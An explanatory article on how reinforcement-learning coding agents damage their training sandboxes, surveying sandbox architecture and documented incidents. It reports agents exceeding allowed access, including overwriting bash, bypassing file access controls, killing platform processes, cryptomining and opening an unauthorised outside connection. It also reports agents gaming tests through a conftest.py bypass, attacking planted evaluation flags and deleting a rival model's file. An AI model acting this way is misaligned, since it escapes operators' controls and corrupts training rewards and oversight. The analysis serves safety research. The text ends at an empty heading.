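# How reinforcement-learning coding agents damage their training sandboxes, and what containment costs

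## What is a training sandbox, and what in it can an agent damage?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by issuing commands to a computer and reading their output until it submits its work. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result (usually by running tests), and training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely and those that led to a low score less likely. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt, from the first command to the final score, is called a rollout. Because the agent's commands actually run, each rollout needs its own computer, or something that looks like one from the inside. This isolated environment is the sandbox.

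Isolation matters because nobody can predict which commands a partly trained model will run. Agents have corrupted filesystems, filled disks and crashed the operating systems they were running on. The harm depends on which part of the sandbox a command affects and what else relies on it.

Much of the public evidence comes from three companies that run sandboxes for their own training. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains and evaluates its models. One unit of the platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's equivalent, which ran 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks across 122 training runs for coding agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports only that Tencent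 runs "millions" a day for reinforcement learning. All three figures are the companies' own counts, and they are not quite comparable because DeepSeek's covers evaluation and the building of new tasks as well as training.

### One rollout from start to finish

The Sandman paper describes a software-repair rollout in detail. A task consists of an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), a repository of code at a fixed earlier version called the base commit, a set of tests, and an image, which is the stored set of files from which a sandbox starts. The tasks in the 122 runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of 500 issues from real Python projects.

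A worker program outside the sandbox picks up the task and requests a sandbox. Sandman starts one from the task's image, typically with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and adds a small helper program, execd. Once execd passes a health check, the work begins. The model runs on GPUs elsewhere. It produces a command, which the worker sends over the network to execd. Execd runs the command in a bash shell (the usual Linux command interpreter) and returns the output, which the model uses to produce its next command.

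The shell stays open between commands and keeps its working directory, settings and background processes, so changes accumulate. If the tenth command deletes a library, every later command runs without it. In rollouts that Amazon sampled from two of its four groups of runs, the sandbox spent 74 to 91 per cent of its lifetime waiting for the model.

When the agent stops, the trainer (the program that runs the whole loop) extracts a patch, the list of changes to the code since the base commit. It applies the patch in a grading sandbox, a second environment started from the same image, and runs the official tests there. In the current version the patch leaves out test-configuration files, because an earlier agent used one, conftest.py, to bypass the tests. The test result becomes the reward. Amazon's runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task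 eight times and training favours the actions from attempts that scored above the group's average. The learner updates the model and the trainer releases both sandboxes. A rollout can use two grading sandboxes, and grading accounted for about 1.9 million of the 3.1 million sandboxes, while the rollouts themselves used 1.2 million.

Amazon's system transfers only the patch to a separate grading sandbox, so a ruined Python installation may stop the agent from finishing but does not affect the tests. Other systems test the work in the agent's own sandbox. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives every attempt one fresh sandbox and checks the final state there by running code. Huang and colleagues likewise describe a final test phase in the same sandbox, after setup and the agent's commands. When tests run in the sandbox the agent used, anything it broke can directly affect the score.

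### Kernels, containers and microVMs

A process is a running program. To use the disk, the network or another process's memory, it sends a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. The kernel also maintains the filesystem, which consists of the tree of files and directories and the records of where each file's contents lie on the disk. An error in those records can make a machine lose files that no command touched. Root is the administrator's account on a Linux system, and the kernel lets it do almost anything, including replacing system programs and killing other users' processes.

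Docker's *What is a container* describes a container as a process with its own files that shares the machine's kernel with every other container on it. A virtual machine boots a complete operating system with its own kernel, which is safer but usually takes more resources. MicroVMs are virtual machines with most of the emulated hardware removed, so they start quickly and use little memory. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports an overhead of less than 5 MB for each microVM with a minimal Linux kernel inside. A Firecracker microVM doesn't share the host's kernel or files, so AWS's instructions for starting one have the user supply a kernel file and a disk image.

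Tencent runs its sandboxes on gVisor rather than in ordinary containers or microVMs. Google Cloud describes gVisor as a kernel that runs as a normal, unprivileged process. Programs in the sandbox send their system calls to gVisor, so far fewer requests reach the host's kernel. Sandman uses only ordinary containers. DSec mostly runs containers and microVMs, but it also offers full virtual machines for systems such as Android and a lighter service for short, self-contained jobs.

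Docker's *What is an image?* explains that nobody can modify an image after it is created, and that an image consists of layers, each a set of changes to the files below. DSec builds a sandbox by stacking a base system, the task's repository with its dependencies, and whatever tools the agent needs, all of them read-only. It then adds a writable layer on top, which holds every change the agent makes. If an agent deletes every file it can, it changes only its own writable layer, and other sandboxes built on the same image can still read the original files.

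### Why agents get root and most of a Linux system

Sandman runs the model's commands as root, and DSec's sample code for opening a sandbox also sets the first user to root. This is mostly for practical reasons, since installing a system package means writing to directories that only root may change, and much repair work consists of installing things until the code runs. Huang and colleagues want environments close enough to a real machine to run package managers, build tools, browsers and emulators without modification. Tan and colleagues have to handle over a dozen programming languages and many build systems, and they plan for a setting where any project may turn up.

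An incomplete system can also make correct code fail its tests. One of Tencent's test cases came from syncthing, a file-synchronisation program. It passed in ordinary containers but failed under gVisor, where 16 of its subtests stopped because gVisor had not yet implemented one system call for copying data between files. An agent with a correct patch would have scored zero on it. Any feature that an operator removes for safety may be one that some project's tests require, and with hundreds of thousands of project instances, nobody can check this by hand.

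It is less clear whether agents need root as often as they get it. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, which are known correct solutions, under varying conditions, including as root and as an ordinary user. The verdict changed with the conditions on fifteen tasks. The team traced eleven of these changes to blocked network access, four to processor limits, and none to the user account, so the tests in this collection seem to run well enough without root. But these were finished solutions in images that already held their dependencies, an easier case than an agent in the middle of a repair. The same team also found that outcomes did depend on the user account when agents' patches installed stand-in packages. The result supports trying ordinary accounts in grading sandboxes, but it provides little evidence about whether agents need root during the rollout.

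Root in a container can do less than root on a bare machine because the kernel restricts it. Sandman could restrict root further. For example, its containers don't map root to an ordinary account on the host, the machine that runs many sandboxes together.

### What lies within the agent's reach

An agent can most easily damage the task's own files, which include the repository, its version history and its tests. Corrupting them hurts the agent's own rollout, and the resulting low score is usually deserved. But the trainer has to read the patch from the same repository, so an agent that wrecks the version history can presumably lose a correct fix too.

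Much of the other software in the sandbox depends on its system programs, which include the shell, Python, the package manager, and the shared libraries. The writable layer confines any change to these programs to one sandbox, but within that sandbox the change affects the project's code, any tests that run there, and the platform's own tools. Amazon mounts execd read-only so that the agent can't edit it directly. However, execd relies on the bash and Python 3 in the task image, so an agent that breaks either one will probably lose its connection to the sandbox. The damage is limited to a single rollout unless the operator reuses the sandbox. Sandman has an option to reuse a grading sandbox up to eight times after its first use, with checks between uses, and a fault that the checks miss would affect the grading of someone else's patch.

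An agent can also damage the platform's helper processes. DSec places two kinds in each container or virtual machine. Aether is a proxy that keeps a channel open to the management program on the host, and chronus runs commands and handles files, with one instance for each shell session. If the channel to aether closes, the management program marks the whole sandbox as failed, so an agent that kills aether loses the rollout however good its code was. A process that can write to chronus's communication socket may be able to pass off its own messages as the trainer's requests, and the logs may contain leftover answers. An agent that exploits either does subtler harm, because the rollout continues and training uses a score that the agent did not earn.

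Operators differ in how much of this machinery they keep inside the sandbox. Amazon runs the agent's control program, which relays messages between the model and its tools, outside the sandbox. DeepSeek used to run this program on the GPU machines, but since its V4.1 model it has run it in the sandbox with the agent's tools, so that a rollout survives when the scheduler interrupts the GPU job. This avoids losing the work done in long rollouts, but it means an agent with root might also break the control program.

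An agent can disrupt other people's rollouts through a shared kernel or disk. When a container crashes its kernel, every other container on that kernel stops too. The number of sandboxes that one failure can take down is called its blast radius, and it can be large with containers. DeepSeek has run 3,200 of them on one machine, though it puts them inside virtual machines, so they share a guest kernel and there is a further barrier between them and the physical machine. Sandman's containers share the host's own kernel, on a cluster that also runs other jobs, and Yan and colleagues state that they claim no protection against a malicious neighbour. If a sandbox has its own kernel, as with a microVM or gVisor, a kernel crash should affect only that sandbox, but it may still share a disk with others. In DSec, both containers and microVMs write agents' changes to the host's local disk, so an agent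 that fills the disk takes space from every other sandbox on the machine.

Damage through the network can spread beyond the host. Agents have legitimate uses for a connection, mainly downloading packages, and DSec lets each task allow some sources and block others. The package mirrors serve many sandboxes at once, and Huang and colleagues warn that a mirror outage can make agents fail tasks and so corrupt the reward across a whole run. Sandboxes can also reach one another. When Amazon's engineers tested their live cluster, they found that an unrelated container could run commands inside other sandboxes, because execd did not require credentials at the time. An intruder with that kind of access to a grading sandbox could alter the files under test and therefore the reward. The engineers saw no agent exploit the gap, but they did not search the records for such a case. Execd now requires a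 separate token for each sandbox.

Some of Amazon's earlier runs had also left open a path to the cloud's metadata service, which issues access credentials to machines that request them. The engineers chose not to test what those credentials would unlock. Such a path exposes the operator's cloud account as well as the training run, and an open outbound connection also exposes other people's computers. *LEGO-RL* therefore enforces its network restrictions through a privileged companion process that the agent cannot modify. Sandman installs its network rules from separate containers that run before the agent's own, so even an agent with root access inside the sandbox cannot remove them.

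## What damage has been documented?

Operators and researchers have published first-hand accounts of about a dozen cases in which agents damaged, or tried to damage, the systems they ran on. Agents have crashed kernels, shut down a filesystem, filled a disk, killed the processes that kept their own sandboxes running, and diverted training hardware to mining cryptocurrency. Most of the accounts are a sentence or two long and leave out the model, the date or how many times the incident happened.

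Five of the cases come from DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues describe them in one short passage on agent misbehaviour, but don't give a model, date or count for any of them or say whether they occurred in training or evaluation. DeepSeek used DSec to train and evaluate its models from V3.2 (2025) to V4.1 (2026), so the cases probably fall within that period.

### System programs and libraries

DeepSeek's agents tried to overwrite /bin/bash, the program file of the shell that runs their commands. Chronus, DSec's helper process for running commands, starts bash for some operations, so an agent that replaced bash with its own version might get past checks or insert commands into later shell sessions. Huang and colleagues list these attempts among the ways agents searched for leftover answers. They do not say whether any attempt succeeded or broke a sandbox.

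A clearer case comes from training at the company General Reasoning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation, in which one lead agent can hire up to eight specialists. The same model runs every agent, and they all work as root in a single sandbox. Some agents moved system libraries, the files of shared code that most programs load when they start. Without the right libraries, even a command that lists a directory can fail. Moving them ended the agent's own session and, because the sandbox is shared, presumably the other agents' work too.

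Root in these sandboxes holds only four of the special privileges that Linux can grant, but it can still rewrite almost any file, including the compilers, the libraries and the platform's own command runner. Zarov and colleagues point out that an agent could also replace several of the tools that check for tampering, and the checks would then miss the tampering, though they had not seen an agent do this.

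The third account also comes from training but is much weaker. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in Docker containers without network access. The logs contained attempts at commands "like" `chattr -i`, which Verma says makes files immutable. On Linux, however, `chattr +i` makes a file immutable, so that even root can't change or delete it until someone clears the setting with `chattr -i`. Either the command or the explanation must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the agent was trying to lock files or unlock them.

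In the book, Verma reports that an agent tried risky commands and warns that such commands can jam the environment or interfere with the tests, but does not report that they broke a sandbox. Verma describes six successive training runs on these tasks and does not say which of them produced the attempts.

### The processes that keep a sandbox running

Agents in the Avalon-M1 training run also killed process 1, the first process that starts in a sandbox. When it ends, the sandbox normally ends too. Other agents killed the platform's execution agent, which despite its name is an ordinary program that runs the model's commands. Others tried to trace this program, which means attaching to it while it runs to observe or control it. Each of these actions ended the agent's session. The sandboxes ran on gVisor, so each had its own kernel, and Zarov and colleagues report no effect on any other sandbox.

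An agent can also end its own session by accident. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes two evaluation trials in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this. The agent had started a data-processing script in the background and later tried to stop it by killing every process whose command line contained the script's name. The agent's own command line contained the full task description, which named the script, so the agent killed its own process along with the script.

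The same mistake could do far more harm in a sandbox that shares its processes with the host. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran software-repair tasks in Apptainer, a container system its engineers could use without root access to the cluster. Each task had its own files but shared the host's memory and processes. A careless kill command could therefore stop the training job or the server running the model, and a process that used too much memory could crash the whole machine. NVIDIA added controls against both risks but does not describe an actual incident.

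Sometimes a sandbox becomes unusable while its processes are still running. In the neuroscience evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6's terminal session hung for 82 minutes before it recovered. Amazon had a related problem in production. Yan and colleagues found that when a command timed out, processes it had started could keep running and jam the sandbox, which still passed its health checks. The agent's command triggered the problem, but the fault was in execd, Amazon's helper program, which had failed to stop all of those processes.

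### Filesystems and disks

In the worst filesystem case, a DeepSeek agent tried to bypass an access control to read protected files. DeepSeek had restricted which files and communication channels its agents could reach because agents were searching them for answers. The attempt corrupted the metadata (the records of where files lie on the disk) of XFS, a common Linux filesystem, and forced the filesystem to shut down. XFS does this when it finds serious errors in its metadata, since further writing could destroy more data.

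Huang and colleagues do not say how many sandboxes lost their files, or for how long, but their description of the platform suggests that many could have. DSec's microVMs keep their writable files on ext4, a different filesystem from the damaged one, so the damaged disk probably held containers' files. If it was the host's shared local disk, one agent's damage would have affected every container on it.

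Another DeepSeek agent consumed tens of gigabytes of storage without writing a file. It ran `yes`, a standard Linux program that prints the same line repeatedly until stopped. Chronus records what each command prints so that the trainer can collect it later, and it kept recording the output. Huang and colleagues do not report that the disk ran out of space or that other sandboxes were affected.

Amazon's engineers measured how quickly this kind of output builds up by deliberately reproducing the problem. They fed an endless stream of output to an older version of execd, which held the output in memory. The kernel killed it after 9.6 seconds, when it reached its 2 GiB limit. A newer version, which kept only a limited amount and discarded the rest, got through 5,264 MiB before the command reached its normal time limit of 20 seconds. At that speed, ten gigabytes takes less than 40 seconds. Writing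 to a disk may well be slower, but an agent could plausibly produce DeepSeek's tens of gigabytes within a few minutes.

The one documented case of a disk filling up comes from an evaluation. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models small enough for a single graphics card could reproduce known security flaws. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and has to construct an input that crashes the program. In a preliminary run, the smallest model got stuck in a loop and filled the writable disk. The smallest model in the study was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The researchers used the models' official weights without further training, so the loop did not result from reinforcement learning in their sandbox. They set storage limits before the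 360 runs they report. They do not say how the full disk affected anything else on the machine.

### Kernels

DeepSeek reports two kernel crashes, one of them caused by a simple text search. An agent used grep, a program that looks for text in files, to search every file under the root directory. That included the files in /proc, whose contents the kernel generates when a program reads them. Reading one of these files, which reports how the system is using memory, triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

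The second crash happened in a security task. The agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine through forwarded commands, but the attack commands ran in the agent's own container and crashed the kernel underneath it. Huang and colleagues group this with accidents and execution mistakes, but they do not explain whether the agent or the forwarding set-up was at fault.

The security task ran in a container, so the crash probably stopped every other sandbox on the same kernel. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the agent doing the text search was in a container or a microVM. In a microVM, the crash would have ended only one rollout.

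### Training hardware: the ROME incident

An agent at Alibaba used the company's training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the team that built ROME, an open model for coding and other multi-step tasks, describes the incident. Mining earns digital currency by running long calculations, which can take up all of a machine's processing power. The mining increased the operator's costs and slowed training, but the paper does not mention any broken files or kernels.

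The team learned of this from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from its own training metrics or sandbox software. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptomining. The engineers first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. The engineers then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had initiated the steps that led to the traffic. An agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba. Neither the mining nor the connection had been requested in any task.

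This is a reasonable way to trace the cause, and repeated matches across runs are better evidence than a single one. But the team does not publish the logs, the number of episodes, the dates or how much computing time it lost. The firewall alert was only for traffic "consistent with" mining. The team later states as fact that the agent used GPU capacity for mining, but does not describe what confirmed this, such as a mining program or a record of GPU use.

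It is also unclear which model was responsible. The account appears in a section on preparing training data and begins with the team generating rollouts for that purpose, a process that elsewhere in the report involves several language models. But the team matched the alerts to reinforcement-learning records and attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The model was therefore probably a version of ROME in training, although the report does not name the version.

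The same report claims that when an agent crashes, gets stuck or damages its files, ROCK, Alibaba's sandbox manager, confines the failure to that agent's sandbox and other tasks on the machine are not disturbed. It also says that ROCK applies separate network restrictions to each sandbox. The mining does not strictly contradict the claim about crashes and damaged files, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim about network restrictions, because forbidden traffic reached the company's firewall and the team itself describes the behaviour as falling outside the intended sandbox.

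The restrictions may have been missing from those runs or too loose, or the team may have added them afterwards. The report does not specify which. It also does not explain how sandboxed code got access to GPUs, which many systems keep on separate machines. It includes no test of ROCK's isolation, so the claim of containment describes the system's intended design rather than a measured result.

### How often does it happen?

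No public report appears to give the share of rollouts in which an agent damages its sandbox. The nearest figures come from Avalon-M1. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions for signs of trouble and confirmed each finding in the raw logs. They found agents probing the platform in 25 of the 147 environments, or sets of training tasks. In one of these, a capture-the-flag security exercise in which the participant breaks into a system to find hidden text, agents probed the platform in 23 of 146 sessions, or about 16 per cent.

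This 16 per cent measures probing, not damage. Some probing ended sessions, by killing process 1 or moving libraries, but Zarov and colleagues don't say in how many of the 23 sessions this happened. The exercise was also about breaking into systems, which invites probing more than an ordinary bug fix does. Zarov and colleagues give no session counts for the other 24 environments, so nobody can calculate an overall rate from their figures.

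By contrast, Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems with Sandman and related systems at Amazon, and none involved an agent overwriting a system program, corrupting a filesystem or crashing a kernel. Most were problems in the surrounding cluster, such as overloaded services, a shortage of network addresses or slow image downloads. This is some evidence that severe damage was uncommon, since the agents ran as root in more than a million rollout sandboxes. But Yan and colleagues compiled the list from notes, logs, audits and probes, and they warn that it is not a representative count of failures. The causes of several problems remain unknown.

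The list could easily miss an agent that ruined only its own sandbox, because the result would look much like any other failed attempt. Amazon systematically searched 211,625 rollouts for one kind of interference, changes to test-configuration files. Among the rollouts that training had counted as successes, it found ten matching patches, none of which had changed the verdict. A similar search for damaged system files would give a better estimate of how often this damage occurs than a list of incidents does, but Yan and colleagues do not report one.

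Other developers report failures without distinguishing those that agents caused. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, attributes a significant portion of training failures to the environment, but the causes it describes include problems with image downloads and wrongly set system variables, which are faults in the platform.

Accidental deletion may be more common than any of the damage in these reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from people who used coding agents on their own computers. In one, Claude Code deleted all the user's files in a home directory. In another, it deleted a repository's version history, including at least 76 commits (saved changes) that the user had not yet uploaded. These complaints show that agents sometimes delete far more than they were asked to, but they come from everyday use and don't show how often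 this happens in training. The operator of a training sandbox may never look into such a deletion, because it destroys only a disposable copy, whereas people notice and report losing files on their own computers.

Some researchers treat a wrecked system as a normal way for an attempt to end. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes a self-training experiment in which a model explores a network of containers and takes over their storage. Each attempt ends when the model has taken all the space it can or has broken the system too badly to use, and the software then generates a new system. The description of this design does not include how often each ending occurred.

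### How well documented are the cases?

The table covers the cases from training, the cases from DeepSeek's mixed workloads, and the evaluation in which a disk filled up. None of the accounts includes the date of the incident.

| Case | Source | Model | Setting | Count | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to overwrite bash | Huang and colleagues | Not given | Training or evaluation | Not given | None |
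| Corrupted XFS metadata | Huang and colleagues | Not given | Training or evaluation | One described | Filesystem shut down |
| Search that reached /proc | Huang and colleagues | Not given | Training or evaluation | One described | Kernel crashed |
| Attack commands in the agent's own container | Huang and colleagues | Not given | Training or evaluation | One described | Kernel crashed |
| Endless output | Huang and colleagues | Not given | Training or evaluation | One described | Tens of gigabytes stored |
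| Killed processes and moved libraries | Zarov and colleagues | Avalon-M1-Mini, 120 billion parameters | Training | Not given separately from other probing | Agents' own sessions ended |
| Attempts to change file protection | Verma | Unnamed, 14 billion parameters | Training | Not given | None |
| Loop that filled the disk | García-Carrasco and colleagues | Smallest model tested | Evaluation | One preliminary run | Writable disk full |
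| Cryptomining | *Let It Flow* | Probably a version of ROME | Training | Intermittent, over several runs | Computing time lost, amount not given |

All of these accounts come from people who ran the systems and could read the logs, which makes them better evidence than second-hand stories, but there is no sign that anyone outside the teams has checked them. Most are also given as reasons for a safeguard: DeepSeek's cases for its access controls, the ROME incident for a set of safety training data, Verma's for advice to filter commands, and the full disk for a storage limit. Teams choosing examples for this purpose will tend to pick striking ones, so the accounts are little guide to how typical such incidents are.

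The Avalon-M1 account is the best documented of those from training. The team names the model, explains how it searched for misbehaviour and reports what happened to the sessions. The accounts of DeepSeek's two accidents with ordinary commands are also fairly convincing, despite missing details, because Huang and colleagues give a specific mechanism for each. For example, they name the file that triggered the kernel bug, so another engineer could test the claim on an affected kernel. The cryptomining incident is the most serious on the list, but it is harder to assess because outsiders have only the team's own description.

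## Why do agents trained on rewards break things, and can training reduce it?

An agent may damage its sandbox while looking for an answer or a way to pass the tests. It may make an ordinary mistake, as people do at a command line. Or training may generate so many varied attempts that some include a destructive command by chance. An incident can have more than one of these causes, but the remedies differ. For example, hiding leaked answers better won't stop an agent from searching the wrong directory.

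Whatever the immediate cause, a reward based on final tests takes little account of the damage.

### What the reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described this gap before coding agents like these existed. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it has no reason to go around a vase in its path. The paper calls such harm a negative side effect. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest.

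Suppose a trainer gives a coding agent 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they fail, then compares each attempt with its group's average, as GRPO does. If four of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt scores 0.5 above the average. One of the four may also have deleted the sandbox's compiler after its last build, but it still gets the same score if the tests don't need the compiler. In its simplest form, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so this update makes the deletion slightly more likely along with the useful edits. Some failing attempts will contain similar deletions, and updates from those attempts make deletion less likely. Over many rollouts, these effects should roughly cancel out, so that the reward neither encourages nor discourages the deletion.

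Harm to a neighbour is worse because the wrong rollout is penalised. If an agent finishes its work and then fills a shared disk, another agent's tests may fail for lack of space. Training then discourages the second agent's actions, which didn't cause the failure, while the first agent keeps its full score. The first agent could even gain if both were attempting the same task and the trainer records the failure as a zero. If the group's average drops from 0.5 to 0.375 as a result, the first agent's score is 0.625 above average instead of 0.5.

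Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, give a formal definition of the wider problem. They distinguish the true reward, which captures everything the designer cares about, from the proxy reward that training actually uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), A and B, for which

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) but J_true(B) < J_true(A),

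where J is the reward a policy earns on average. To take invented numbers, let policy A pass 60 per cent of its tasks and harm nobody. Policy B passes 62 per cent, but in one rollout in 1,000 it fills a shared disk and makes 100 neighbouring rollouts fail. If the proxy counts only each rollout's own tests, it favours B. But B's accidents destroy about 0.06 passes per rollout (0.001 × 100 × 0.62), so its true value is about 0.56, below A's 0.60.

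An agent's behavior can fit this definition even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. "Reward hacking" usually has a narrower meaning, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and an agent can cause side effects without doing that.

The tests protect some of the sandbox, because an agent that breaks something it needs to finish the task or pass the tests will usually lose its reward. An agent has the least incentive to avoid damage that happens late in the rollout, outside the repository or to a shared resource.

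### Answer-seeking, mistakes and exploration

DeepSeek's account gives the clearest support to the explanation that agents cause damage while looking for answers. Huang and colleagues separate this damage from failures caused by "ordinary commands and execution mistakes", and they put the corrupted XFS filesystem in the first group. The agent used a system request that swaps the stored contents of two files, apparently to move protected contents into a file it could already open. Other agents looked for answers outside the sandbox by scanning the network for package mirrors, using a proxy for Go packages to fetch code from GitHub, and installing newer releases of packages that might already contain the function they were supposed to write.

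This behaviour looks too purposeful to be random, but it doesn't show that the reward taught the agents to do it, because Huang and colleagues don't report whether such attempts earned higher scores or became more common during training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's safety tests, describes a test of how often a model will attack its surroundings when the honest route is very hard. The test used a set of the hardest hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden text, the flag. OpenAI planted another flag in the infrastructure around the exercise, where the model was not supposed to look. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4 per cent of cases when OpenAI ran it at maximum reasoning effort without its usual safeguards.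 OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary bug fixes, but it does support the idea that agents under pressure for a result will attack the test environment.

Some damage is hard to explain as an attempt to find answers. The Avalon-M1 agents that killed process 1 ended their own sessions, which can't have helped them pass. They may have been probing for a weakness and made a mistake. DeepSeek's agent used a common command in the wrong place when it ran a text search over the whole filesystem. The search crashed the kernel, and the agent probably lost the reward as well. The small Qwen model that filled a disk had not been trained in that sandbox.

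Reinforcement learning should reduce mistakes that are frequent and lower the agent's score. It has much less effect on rare mistakes, since a crash that happens once in a million rollouts contributes almost nothing to the updates. It also has little effect on mistakes that don't lower the score. For instance, the agent that left `yes` running may have scored just as well on its own tests.

Exploration may cause some of the damage. A model chooses its next words partly at random, which is why eight attempts at one task differ, and GRPO can learn only if some attempts do better than others. The same randomness produces odd commands, and at millions of sandboxes a day even very unlikely ones turn up. If exploration were the main cause of damage, destructive commands should be rare but spread across all kinds of task, and about as common in early versions of a model as in later ones. None of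 the published accounts includes the counts needed to check this.

The limited evidence suggests that chance plays a secondary role. In one security exercise, Avalon-M1 agents probed the platform in about 16 per cent of sessions, far too often to be a rare accident of sampling. Exchanging the contents of two files on XFS takes specialist knowledge and a reason to use it. An agent could still first find a trick through random variation, and if the trick led to a pass, the reward could then make it a habit. The reward would not reinforce a command that earns nothing, such as one that prints endlessly, in this way.

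### Did reinforcement learning cause the ROME incident?

*Let It Flow*, the ROME team's paper, makes the strongest causal claim in the public record. It presents the cryptomining and the unauthorised outside connection as behaviours that an agent "can spontaneously produce" during reinforcement learning, and calls them instrumental side effects of tool use under that training. The firewall and training records suggest that the behaviour happened during reinforcement learning, but they can't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

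The behaviour might have come from earlier training. Before any reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on about 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and reasoning material, then on about 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour from stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen coding model, working in sandboxes. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. The model could have learnt how to open a tunnel or run a miner at any of these stages, or in its original training on general text. Reinforcement learning may just have given it many opportunities to run commands on a machine with a network connection.

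The mining software may instead have come from outside, for example hidden in a package the agent installed. That would fit the logs, which show the agent starting the steps "that led to" the network activity. The team doesn't mention checking the packages. This explanation fits the outside connection less well, because the team states that the agent both set it up and used it.

The team calls the mining instrumental, which implies that it served some further goal, but they don't name one in their report. The reward doesn't obviously explain it either, since mining doesn't make tests pass, and the team agrees that none of this behaviour was necessary for the tasks. An outside connection is easier to explain, since an agent could use it to get around a blocked download.

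A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. The team could take checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before reinforcement learning, several points during it and the end, and run them all on the same tasks with the same tools, network rules and sampling settings. People who did not know which checkpoint produced which rollout would count the unauthorised connections. If the rate is near zero before reinforcement learning and climbs during it, the team's claim becomes much stronger. If the earliest checkpoint makes these connections as often as the later ones, the cause predates reinforcement learning.

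If the rate rose, the cause could be the reward or just the extra rounds of training. To find out, the team could train a second copy on the same tasks with the rewards shuffled among the attempts. That copy would get as many updates, but the rewards would not favor one action over another.

Measuring rare behaviour takes many rollouts. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of two in 10,000 from one in 10,000, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team would need about 235,000 rollouts from each checkpoint. That is expensive but possible for a large operator, since it is about a fifth of the rollout sandboxes that Amazon used in two weeks. Developers already make similar comparisons for other behaviour. OpenAI, for instance, tracked throughout training how often Astra's reasoning about being graded or monitored seemed to affect its actions.

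### Harmful code during training

*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled study of harm during training. It looked for harmful behaviour that the reward does not incentivise, such as deleting files, using up memory or sending data to an outside server. The models were trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems. Each wrote a Python program, a machine ran it, and the test results became the reward.

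The researchers changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the problem. They wrote 36 versions for each of three levels of suggestion, 108 in all. Prompts at the first level contained an instruction to do something harmful, those at the second contained a hint, and those at the third described only a situation that might lead the model to do harm. One third-level prompt described a developer called Bob who would lose out if a colleague's new model went into use, and included the location of that model's file. In one run, the model being tested solved the coding problem and inserted a command to delete the file.

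Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, behaved harmfully in 74.4 per cent of training runs when given only the background situation, and in 100 per cent when given explicit instructions. With only the background, the other seven models ranged from 3.3 to 29.2 per cent. In the prompts about storage, which are directly relevant to sandboxes, six of the eight models wrote disk-filling code in at least two-thirds of runs, even with only the background.

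A run counted as harmful if any harmful program appeared during it, so the share of programs that did harm could be far lower than 74.4 per cent. The 36 prompts covered ten kinds of harm, so each kind was tested with only three or four prompts. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the prompts to create a motive, and they expect such behaviour to be sporadic in current practice.

The models in that experiment wrote single programs. In a further test, two Qwen models worked more like the agents in this field, using shell commands to find the coding problem in a directory. The background was now in the same directory, in a file called important_msg.txt. The harmful share rose from 3.3 to 84.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 5.8 to 69.2 per cent for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their environment. The file's name probably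 contributed, as did the task, which required the models to search the directory and read its contents.

The study mostly shows that models act on a tempting context while they happen to be in training. It provides less evidence about whether rewards teach models to do harm. The researchers tracked the rate of harmful attempts step by step in only one case, in which Llama was explicitly instructed to leak data. Training on the code reward made that rate fall quickly to a low level, though not to zero. Llama tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so it failed the tests. The rate rose when the researchers added a reward for following instructions, which is not surprising because the instructions asked for the harm.

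This result comes from one model in one scenario, but it agrees with the reasoning about rewards above. The tests discouraged harm because it got in the way of the solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that a more capable model might solve the task and do harm in the same program, and then the code reward would no longer discourage the harm.

### Training agents to avoid destructive actions

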